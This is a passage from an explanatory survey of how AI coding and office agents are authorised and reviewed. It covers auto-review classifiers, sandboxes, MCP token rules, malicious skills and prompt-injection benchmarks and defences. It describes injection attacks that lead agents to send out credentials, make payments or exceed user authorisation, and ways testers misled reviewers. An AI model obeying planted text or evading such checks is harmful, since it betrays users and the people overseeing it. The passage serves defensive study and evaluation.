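In the rule-based system, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as the actions came up. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, while people who were asked about every action approved 40%. Yan can't say why the rates differed, though setting the rules may have made people feel protected. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited extra participants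 only for the rule-based system.

The model in the second system identified all seven unrequested actions and passed them to the person, who approved 46% of them. Sending suspicious actions back to a person can therefore undo much of what an automatic reviewer achieves.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts about everyday consequences, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous command while doing other work. A reasonable user might also welcome some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study. For example, most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

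### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode is a form of per-call authorization in which the reviewer is a model. Claude Code first applies the user's fixed rules. It normally lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because developers can usually reverse edits. A separate model, the classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier also checks writes to certain protected files, even if the user has a rule allowing them. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let almost any command skip the classifier.

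The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple look-ups) and the project's instruction file. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also leaves out tool results, so that text planted in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly. A separate detector scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

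Suppose this kind of classifier reviewed a mail assistant's actions. If the owner asked for a summary and a stranger's message led the assistant to make a payment, the classifier should block the payment because it would see that the owner had asked only for a summary. If the owner had asked the assistant to pay this month's invoices, the classifier would see the account number but not where it came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish details the agent looked up from ones it made up.

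The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages in March.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real harmful actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

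The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through more harmful actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee authorised, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know what they had meant, but would still have to read the approval prompt to catch the mistake.

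When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. If no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues the task.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish its changes. But the classifier has to find that message again each time it reviews an action, and the harness may remove the message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen. Some add-ons, which the company calls mods, can also approve actions, so a user who installs one may be letting it make some of the reviewer's decisions.

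### OpenAI's alternative

Codex's agent needs approval only for actions outside its sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three. OpenAI says Auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often than manual approval.

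| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's visible messages | Hidden from the reviewer | Shown to the reviewer |
| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Relevant ones shown to the reviewer |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user again | Ends the agent's current turn |

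According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can also look up missing information, but it does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Because the reviewer has access to tool results, it can check things that Anthropic's classifier can't, such as where an account number came from, but it is also exposed to text an attacker may have written.

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of simulated cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. It caught 99.3% of simulated injection attacks that tried to run code or steal data, but 90.2% when OpenAI also included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional attacks it missed were too minor to block, and that their own researchers often agreed with the reviewer. Anthropic used different test cases, so we can't tell from these results which company's reviewer is better. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its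 reviewer into approving commands, and the company says it doesn't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

### How far to trust the companies' results

Anthropic benefits when people let its agent run longer. Vorwerck reports on the company's website that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, though this may be because the most enthusiastic users switched it on first.

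Anthropic has also published unfavourable results. In March it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced the feature as a safer alternative to switching off all checks, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans. It was now comparing auto mode with a typical user instead of a careful reviewer, and the evidence for the new default depends heavily on how closely 1,053 paid testers resemble typical users.

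Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, found more failures by putting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The new version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared.

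*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions among the 253 actions tested. Many were file edits, which the classifier never checked. The result therefore reflects Anthropic's choice of which actions to review as much as the classifier's judgement. That choice matters to users because an edit to a project file can do harm when another program later runs it.

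Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Claude resists planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with all permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the reviewer, and the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer adds. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked in three of five attempts, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026). He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that automatic review can also fail when the harness mislabels outside text as the user's own.

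Auto mode is probably an improvement for most people who would otherwise approve prompts without reading them or turn them off. It is much harder to justify for a developer who reads every request before changing a live system, and Anthropic still advises people to review such changes themselves.

### Using a sandbox instead of prompts

A sandbox makes many prompts unnecessary in Claude Code too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two limits that the operating system enforces on Claude Code's commands and any programs they start. Commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are needed because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any secret it could read, and one that could change files anywhere might disable the network limit.

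Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The agent still has to ask when a task needs access to a new address or to anything outside the folder, so someone who works with many outside services will see more prompts or spend more time on settings. But the limits still apply when a person isn't paying attention or a model misinterprets the user's request.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked like a routine task from a colleague. When the company repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of them. A reviewer that compares an agent's actions with the user's instructions would have found no mismatch, because the harmful instructions came from the user. A sandbox could have stopped the theft by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach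 or blocking the connection.

Sandboxes can also fail if their limits are too broad. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own) that has to be able to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list, and it didn't check whose account would receive the files. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the login token issued to that virtual machine.

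## What agent frameworks, protocols and marketplaces permit by default

Claude Code and Codex come with a sandbox and a reviewer. A company that builds its own agent, perhaps to answer customers and issue refunds, usually starts from a framework, which is a software library that supplies most of a harness. Common frameworks let the company choose the agent's tools but don't check what each call does unless the company adds that check. MCP and skill marketplaces also leave much of the checking to other people.

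### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports an independent researcher's audit of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three frameworks control which tools an agent can see and call. None provides per-call authorization by default, which would require fixed code to check the actual values in each tool call before running it and refuse the call if the check fails.

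Suppose a support agent has a refund tool, and a planted message leads the model to request a refund of $400 to a stranger's account. Let $T$ be the agent's tools and $V_n$ the set of correctly formed arguments for tool $n$. The usual default is roughly

$$\mathrm{run}(n, x) \iff n \in T \ \text{and}\ x \in V_n,$$

where $n$ is the tool the model named and $x$ is the values it filled in. The refund tool is in $T$, $400 is a valid amount and the account number has the right form, so the refund goes out. Per-call authorization would add a third condition, $\mathrm{allow}(u, n, x)$, where $u$ is the customer. It could require, for example, that the customer had paid at least $400 and that the money return to the card they used.

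In Stripe's toolkit, the developer also lists the permitted actions, and the Stripe key can be restricted to certain kinds of operation. But within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have checks of its own.

To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a simulated shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. ScopeGate, a control the researcher built, refused the same call. Because no model chose the call, the test shows how the framework handles a bad request but not how often a model makes one.

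According to the audit, the frameworks' documentation says that the integrator, the developer who builds the agent, must add the check. LangChain lets integrators add a step that asks a person for approval, and developers of LlamaIndex tools can write one into the tool. This is partly reasonable, because a framework can't know which bank account belongs to a shop's customer. But a framework could refuse to run any tool that moves money until the integrator had supplied a rule. Felt and colleagues' objection to relying on Android developers also applies here, because many integrators are not security experts and may assume that a well-formed call is a permitted one.

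### How an agent gets a token under MCP

*Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of July 28, 2026, sets detailed rules for deciding whether an agent may use a remote tool server. These rules apply, for example, when a mail assistant first connects to a mail server.

1. The client, which is the part of the harness that talks to tool servers, sends a request without a token. The mail server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens. It should also list the scopes the client needs. A scope is a named kind of access, such as reading files.
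2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address where its developer has published a description of it.
3. The client opens the user's browser. The user signs in and approves a request that names both the mail server and the scopes.
4. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser. The client exchanges this code, together with a secret it created earlier, for an access token. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.
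5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the mail server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server.

The last check matters because an agent may use many servers, some from unknown makers. If a token worked everywhere, the maker of a calendar server could take the token it received and use it to read the user's mail. MCP therefore requires

$$\mathrm{accept}_s(t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{aud}(t) = s,$$

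where $\mathrm{aud}(t)$ is the server that token $t$ names. Clients have had to request tokens for a specific server since June 2025, according to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*. A thief with the mail token can still read the mail, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens.

A tool server often has to call another company's service. It must use a separate token issued for that service, rather than pass on the one it received from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that otherwise the second service might trust a token that nobody had checked properly. The second service's logs could also attribute the request to the wrong program, which would make an attack harder to investigate.

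### A consent that covers too much

The same guidance describes how a shared server can become a confused deputy. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to one outside service, such as a file store. If the proxy uses a single identity for all of them, the file store can identify only the proxy.

The user approves the proxy once, and the file store records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts a login for that client. If the user follows the link, the file store finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token and can then reach the user's files through the proxy.

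The file store has recorded that the user approved the proxy, but access should depend on whether the user approved the client. The file store is applying an old approval to something the user never saw, as Cursor did when it kept trusting a tool server's name after the server's contents had changed. MCP requires the proxy to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before contacting the file store. The proxy's consent page must name the client, the access requested and the address that will receive the result.

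### What the July revision left to developers

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in this revision of MCP and notes that none is a new idea. One deals with a client that uses several authorization servers, where a malicious server tries to obtain a code issued by an honest one. If the response names its issuer, the client must now compare that name with the one it expected. An honest authorization server should include its name but doesn't yet have to, and the check gives no protection when the name is missing.

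The revision also removed sessions, which used to link a client's successive requests. A server that needs to remember something now gives the model a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the model passes it back in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that planted text could expose these handles. A stolen handle would work only on a server that treats possession of the handle as proof of identity, which MCP forbids. But MCP only recommends tying each handle to its user, and the developer has to write that check. Akamai, which sells security services, says the new version ends session hijacking but leaves critical security boundaries to developers.

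Authorization is still optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client get their credentials from the surrounding system instead. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), which examined an earlier version of the protocol, found few unconditional requirements and many optional or conditional provisions, because MCP has to suit very different products.

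Model Context Protocol's rules on scopes favour least privilege, but if a server doesn't specify the scopes it needs, the client should request all those the server lists as supported. The stated reason is that the user and the authorization server can decide what to allow. But few phone users read Android's permission lists, so few users are likely to narrow the request.

Scopes also build up. When an operation needs more access, the client should request

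$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup C,$$

where $S_{\text{old}}$ is the set of scopes it has already requested and $C$ is the set the operation needs. This avoids losing access that other tasks depend on. But if the assistant once needs permission to delete files, it will keep asking for that permission whenever it needs something new.

Even a narrow scope can permit an unacceptable call. For example, if a token allows writing files, a planted instruction can make the agent overwrite the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol lists relying on scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

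### What scans of MCP servers found

Many MCP server operators do not use the authorization rules. Zhou and colleagues measured 7,973 live remote servers in 2026 and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication. Some of these servers may not be dangerous, since a server that offers only public information may not need a login. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports that the same study tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's rules are based, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. These flaws are more worrying than the missing logins because the operators had tried to control access.

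*Exposed by Design* (2026) went further by testing how servers behave. It confirmed 640 internet-facing servers and fully tested 414 of them, which led to 68 vulnerabilities being listed in a public register of security flaws. One server can have several flaws, so these figures don't show what share of the servers were vulnerable.

Earlier researchers analysed code instead of testing live systems. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. These figures don't measure over-privilege, because they count all use, including necessary use such as a weather tool's network access. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites another early study that found 7.2% of servers vulnerable and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

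### Skills that declare too little

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares what skills declare with what they contain. It covers 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, scanned in July and August 2026. A model read every file in each skill, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox.

Half the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, 31% that they could send data over the network and 13% that they could reach credentials. People installing the skills could not see most of these capabilities. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could read, only 770 (13%) declared any tools, and 457 of those could do more than they declared.

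Over-privileged Android apps and Chrome extensions had the opposite problem, declaring permissions they couldn't use, while these skills could use tools they hadn't declared. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has a reason to ask for too much. A skill's list doesn't restrict which tools the skill can use, even when the list is empty. The harness uses the list to decide which tools may run without a prompt, so a longer list removes more prompts.

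Whether a skill is over-privileged depends on what the user asks for, as it does with an agent's tools. *SkillScope* (2026) defines over-privilege this way, which makes it hard to measure across a marketplace. The nearest figure from Pandey and colleagues is the 776 skills (12%) that their model judged likely to expand the agent's authority beyond its task, but the model didn't know what any user would ask for.

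### How many skills are vulnerable or malicious

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them. They searched for suspicious patterns in code and text, then had a model judge the results. This process flagged 26.1% of the analysed skills as vulnerable.

To check it, two researchers labelled 200 other skills by hand. Of the 60 skills the software flagged, 52 were vulnerable (86.7% precision), and it found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills (82.5% recall). The paper gives margins of error of about five percentage points, but these seem to be calculated as if both figures were based on all 200 skills. They are based on only 60 and 63, so nine points is more realistic.

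The two kinds of error roughly cancel. After adjusting for how they had chosen the 200 skills, the researchers put precision at 84.5% and recall at 83.8%, which gives a corrected share of

$$0.261 \times \frac{0.845}{0.838} \approx 0.263.$$

The larger uncertainty comes from the definition of "vulnerable", which covered deliberate data theft, careless code and even a failure to specify which version of another package to use. The 26% figure is therefore not the share of skills that would harm their users.

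Estimates of malicious skills vary much more. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco report on ClawHavoc, a campaign that planted malicious skills in ClawHub, the marketplace associated with OpenClaw. *Technical Report* (2026) also reports manually confirmed malicious skills in ClawHub.

| Source | What it counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Skills with patterns that strongly suggest bad intent | 5.2% of 31,132 |
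| Pandey and colleagues | Skills that a model judged malicious or suspicious | 5.4% of 6,309 |
| Follow-up to Liu and colleagues | Suspicious skills confirmed by running them | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
| *Technical Report* | ClawHub skills confirmed by hand | 76, not a full count |
| Cisco, cited by *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub skills from one campaign | Over 800, about 20% of the marketplace |

The two figures near 5% probably overstate how many skills are meant to harm their own users. Liu and colleagues count downloading a script from the internet as a suspicious pattern, but honest installers do this too. In the later study, about a third of the skills with any threat signal were openly offered as hacking tools. The 0.16% is probably too low, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had flagged, and harmful code might not act during a test.

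Cisco's 20% figure shows how quickly attackers could fill a young marketplace, but it doesn't measure how many people installed the skills. *Technical Report* notes that attackers republish the same skill under new names, and it counts each copy separately. By summer, Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in 3.6% of their ClawHub sample. ClawHub had started scanning skills after publication by then, according to *SkillProbe* (2026). But the lower figure doesn't prove that scanning worked, because the sample left out skills that nobody used, which would exclude many mass-produced copies.

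Different scanners can give different results for the same skill, and so can repeat scans. *Context Matters* (2026) treats scanner results as alerts because no reliable set of known malicious skills exists to test them against. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, they got the same verdict for 84%. They also read 140 apparently harmless skills in full and found no missed threats, so, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 2.1% of such skills are threats. If 2% of the 5,971 skills they classed as harmless were threats, they would have missed about 120, compared with the 338 they flagged.

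### When the add-on is written in plain language

A scan of declared permissions, or even of code, can miss a skill that works entirely through instructions. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 88.5% of skills contained no scripts. Such a skill can tell the agent in ordinary English to read a private file and mention its contents in a reply. The agent opens the file with a tool it already has, so the skill needs no code to do it.

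Installing a skill lets its author direct the agent without changing the agent's permissions. A permission list has no field for this influence, and Pandey and colleagues note that the tool list can't express access to credentials either. Once a skill is allowed to use a shell, listing its other powers adds little, because shell commands can access most of what the user can.

A model can read a skill's instructions and judge their purpose, which is why both large scans used one. But Liu and colleagues' software missed some skills that described harmful actions in innocent terms. Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on the situation. An instruction to send the finished report to the project's usual address is harmless until someone changes that address. Running the skill in a sandbox reveals harm only if the test triggers the harmful step. Half of the skills Pandey and colleagues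 examined appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox.

### Agents that hand authority to other agents

Many harnesses let an agent pass part of a job to a sub-agent, a second agent that reports back to it. A mail assistant might ask a sub-agent to read a long conversation. If the assistant also passes along its payment token, a message planted in that conversation can get the sub-agent to make a payment, even though its task only required reading.

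Dantuluri and Sundi examined how three agent frameworks and MCP handle delegation between agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and found that it carried out calls outside the agent's task. They read the relevant code of CrewAI and AutoGen, two frameworks for teams of agents, and the text of MCP's authorization rules. None of the three frameworks had a built-in way to limit what a sub-agent receives. Each MCP token names the server it is for, which prevents some misuse, but MCP's rules don't require an agent to pass on less authority than it has. They also don't provide a full record of which agent delegated work to which.

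The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access. Their finding about LangGraph matches Mellafe Zuvic's, and anyone can check the public code. Their detailed ratings of MCP are less reliable because two tables in the paper give different ratings for three of the eight requirements.

One of those requirements is that authority can only shrink as agents pass it on:

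$$P_{i+1} \subseteq P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the set of permissions held by the $i$-th agent in the chain. This stops a sub-agent from gaining permissions its parent lacks, but a parent that hands over everything also satisfies it. Least privilege requires the stricter rule

$$P_{i+1} \subseteq P_i \cap N(q_{i+1}),$$

where $N(q_{i+1})$ is the set of permissions that the sub-agent's own task needs. In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, a compromised sub-agent with its parent's full token could perform all 8,100 possible actions. With a token limited to its task, it could perform 1.5 on average. The large difference follows from the setup, in which the software already knew what each task needed.

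Models are poor at working out which permissions an agent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one study in which models gave sub-agents too much access to shared files, and another in which coding agents often requested permissions they didn't need and left out ones they did. Leaving out necessary permissions can push people back towards broad ones, because a sub-agent that lacks access stops working immediately, while one with too much access works normally until someone attacks it.

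## Experiments on attacking agents and limiting their authority

If a framework runs every call the model requests, the danger depends on how often the model follows instructions planted by an attacker. Researchers measure this by hiding instructions in content that an agent has to read. In 2026 tests, some models attempted the planted action every time and others never did, and rewording a request could change a model's behaviour completely. Developers can also limit what an agent can do when it follows a planted instruction. The best of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their creators' own tests, but some also prevented useful work, and others depended on people writing good rules.

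### How researchers test an agent

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became a standard test. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the team chat service Slack, with 74 tools in all. Each trial combines a task from the user with a task from an attacker. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a file the agent has to read contains an instruction to send money somewhere else.

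Besides the attack success rate, researchers report how many of the user's tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to work.

Some studies count every attempt at the attacker's action as a success, which measures the model, while others count only completed actions, which measures the whole system. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, had to correct the results for one AgentDojo attack by hand because the software counted it as successful whenever the model requested the harmful call, even if their defence had blocked it.

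In one AgentDojo test, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, when it had no defence. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar 39.1% for an undefended agent, but the rate ranged from 10% in travel tasks to 84% in Slack tasks, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the test includes.

### How often newer models obey

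AgentDojo gives agents a small set of ready-made tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents run any command inside an isolated environment, as coding agents do. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs and deploying software. The attacks use text planted in places such as file names, settings and program output to try to make the agent steal keys, create administrator accounts or disable safeguards.

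Across 19 models without defences, attacks influenced the agent's actions in an average of 19.6% of runs, according to a model acting as judge, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Software that checked for physical evidence, such as a changed file, detected successful attacks in 15.4% of runs. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a failed attack usually left no warning for the user. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were only slightly more resistant to the attacks.

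The 19.6% average includes old and small models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newest models included are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the average is not an estimate for the best models now available.

Mellafe Zuvic, who audited the agent frameworks, also reports comparing 27 models. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the planted action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagships 18.9%. The test environment blocked these attempts, so nothing was stolen. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Some flagships also had high rates, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no margin of error for the difference between the groups.

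The difference matters because a company that handles thousands of customer messages has a reason to choose a cheaper model. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models by price and suitability for such work, but had no data on which ones companies use.

In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction to take a dangerous action with a request that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task.

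| Model | Attempts after a crude instruction | Attempts when it looked like part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |

The effect was not universal. Latam-GPT's attempts fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish, possibly because the model had trouble producing valid tool calls. All the attacks came from one author's collection, and each took place in a single turn. Still, the three large increases suggest that a stranger's message would be more dangerous if it described the payment as a step in preparing the owner's summary.

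When a planted request is this close to the user's task, it is also harder to tell whether the attack succeeded, because the agent might have done the same thing by mistake without it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of such requests, therefore excludes violations that also occur without a planted instruction.

### Why real attackers may do better

*On Task, Off Track* fixes its instructions in advance and uses the same ones against every model. This makes the comparison fair, but an attacker can choose whatever works best against a particular agent. If $r_k$ is the success rate of planted text $k$, a test with $K$ texts reports

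$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,$$

while an attacker who finds the best text achieves $\max_k r_k$. For GLM-4.7, the average of the two wordings is 64%, but an attacker who knew about both would use the one that worked every time.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

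At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sent a thousand messages would have an 86% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Identical messages would probably fail for the same reason each time, so the real chance could be much lower. But attackers can vary the wording, and they may want only a single payment.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dziemian and colleagues in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading systems with their defences in place. The study recorded more than 8,000 successful attacks, though that count alone doesn't show how often attacks succeeded.

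Adding a detector doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried three models trained to recognise planted instructions, and all three missed many attacks and flagged harmless text. Siu and colleagues explain that an instruction to delete a file can be an attack in one situation and what the user wants in another, so a detector that looks only at the wording can't tell which it is.

Nguyen and colleagues tested defenses on cases they chose because attacks often worked. Telling the agent to be more careful reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while classifiers built for chat safety left it at about 44%. The warning was easy to add, but it also changed how many legitimate tasks the models completed, by amounts that varied between models.

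### Checking the payee and the amount

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's control, uses per-call authorization: it checks each tool call against rules the model cannot change. It does not try to recognise attacks. Suppose the mail assistant's owner has approved one payee, a plumber, and set a $500 limit. When the assistant requests a payment, ScopeGate makes five checks.

1. **Scope.** The payment tool must be on the owner's list. It is, so the request goes on to the next check. ScopeGate would refuse a tool that wasn't listed.
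2. **Authorization.** The account must belong to the plumber. A payment to the stranger fails here, however convincing the message was.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a real number between zero and $500. A $700 payment to the plumber fails.
4. **Idempotency.** The harness must supply a key that identifies this particular payment. This reduces the risk that a repeated request will pay the same bill twice.
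5. **Default deny.** The payment runs only if it has passed every check. If the checking software hits an error, it refuses.

For the payment tool, the rule amounts to

$$\mathrm{allow} \iff \mathrm{account}\in\{\text{plumber}\} \ \wedge\ 0\le \mathrm{amount}\le 500 \ \wedge\ \mathrm{key\ present}.$$

The rules have to come from the owner or another source the model can't influence, and they have to stay the same throughout the conversation.

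ScopeGate blocked all 48 fixed attempts to bypass it, including altered account names and malformed amounts. These tests had found a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount. That version checked only whether the amount was above the limit, and a comparison with this value is always false.

Mellafe Zuvic also had a model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling the model each time why its last request had failed. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised requests. Nine other requests were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate and went through.

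The developer ran this small test on his own product, using one attacking model. The test did not cover timing attacks or attacks that build up over several sessions. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 26%.

Someone can still abuse the payments that ScopeGate allows. A planted message could make the assistant pay the plumber $500 that the owner doesn't owe. The ceiling applies to each payment, and the published rules don't limit the total. The main burden on the owner is keeping the list of payees up to date. This is easy for a few regular bills but defeats the purpose of an assistant meant to pay new suppliers.

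### Blocking dangerous paths

A list of approved payees protects one tool, while SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, sets rules for whole groups of tools, based on what the agent has already read. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces a central policy that users' programs can't override.

Each tool receives labels that describe what it does, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy. While the agent works, SEAgent records which tools, databases and other agents have passed information to it. One rule blocks any path of the form

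$$\text{unfiltered outside source} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \text{sensitive action}.$$

If the mail assistant reads a stranger's message and then tries to make a payment, SEAgent detects that sequence and blocks the payment, without having to decide whether the message contained an instruction. Unlike IPC Inspection on Android, SEAgent takes replies into account, and it also follows information through several agents. In one demonstration, a malicious search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a front door. SEAgent blocked the request because it started with an untrusted agent.

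No attack succeeded against SEAgent in AgentDojo or in InjecAgent, another set of simulated attacks. However, Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for the kinds of attack they then tested. The result also depends on careful labelling, because a model drafted the tool labels and people corrected them. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, whereas ScopeGate refuses anything its policy doesn't list.

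The researchers measured SEAgent's usefulness on a different set of tasks. On single requests, it did about as well as an undefended agent and wrongly blocked only two tasks. With its memory system on, its accuracy over longer conversations was 68%, compared with 73% for the undefended agent. On tasks involving two tools, accuracy fell from 74% to 50%.

In both of the wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to save health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this, as Ji and colleagues say, but it would also let through an attack planted there, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

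The same rule would stop the mail assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email. An administrator could add an exception for approved accounts, but the assistant would then depend on a payee list much like ScopeGate's.

### Finding the narrowest access for a task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the permission scopes that services such as Gmail already define, so the owner doesn't have to write the rules. It keeps the user's login details away from the agent. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope works out the least access the plan requires.

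Choosing scopes can be complicated because they overlap. In Google Calendar, an agent can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way. MiniScope therefore solves

$$\min \sum_{v} \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \text{ covers } e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } e,$$

where $x_v$ is 1 if the agent receives scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. If the plan only involves reading mail, MiniScope chooses a read-only scope over one that also allows deletion.

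The user then approves the scopes once, for the session or permanently. If an agent has read-only access and a planted message tells it to delete an email, the agent would have to request more access, which gives the user a chance to refuse.

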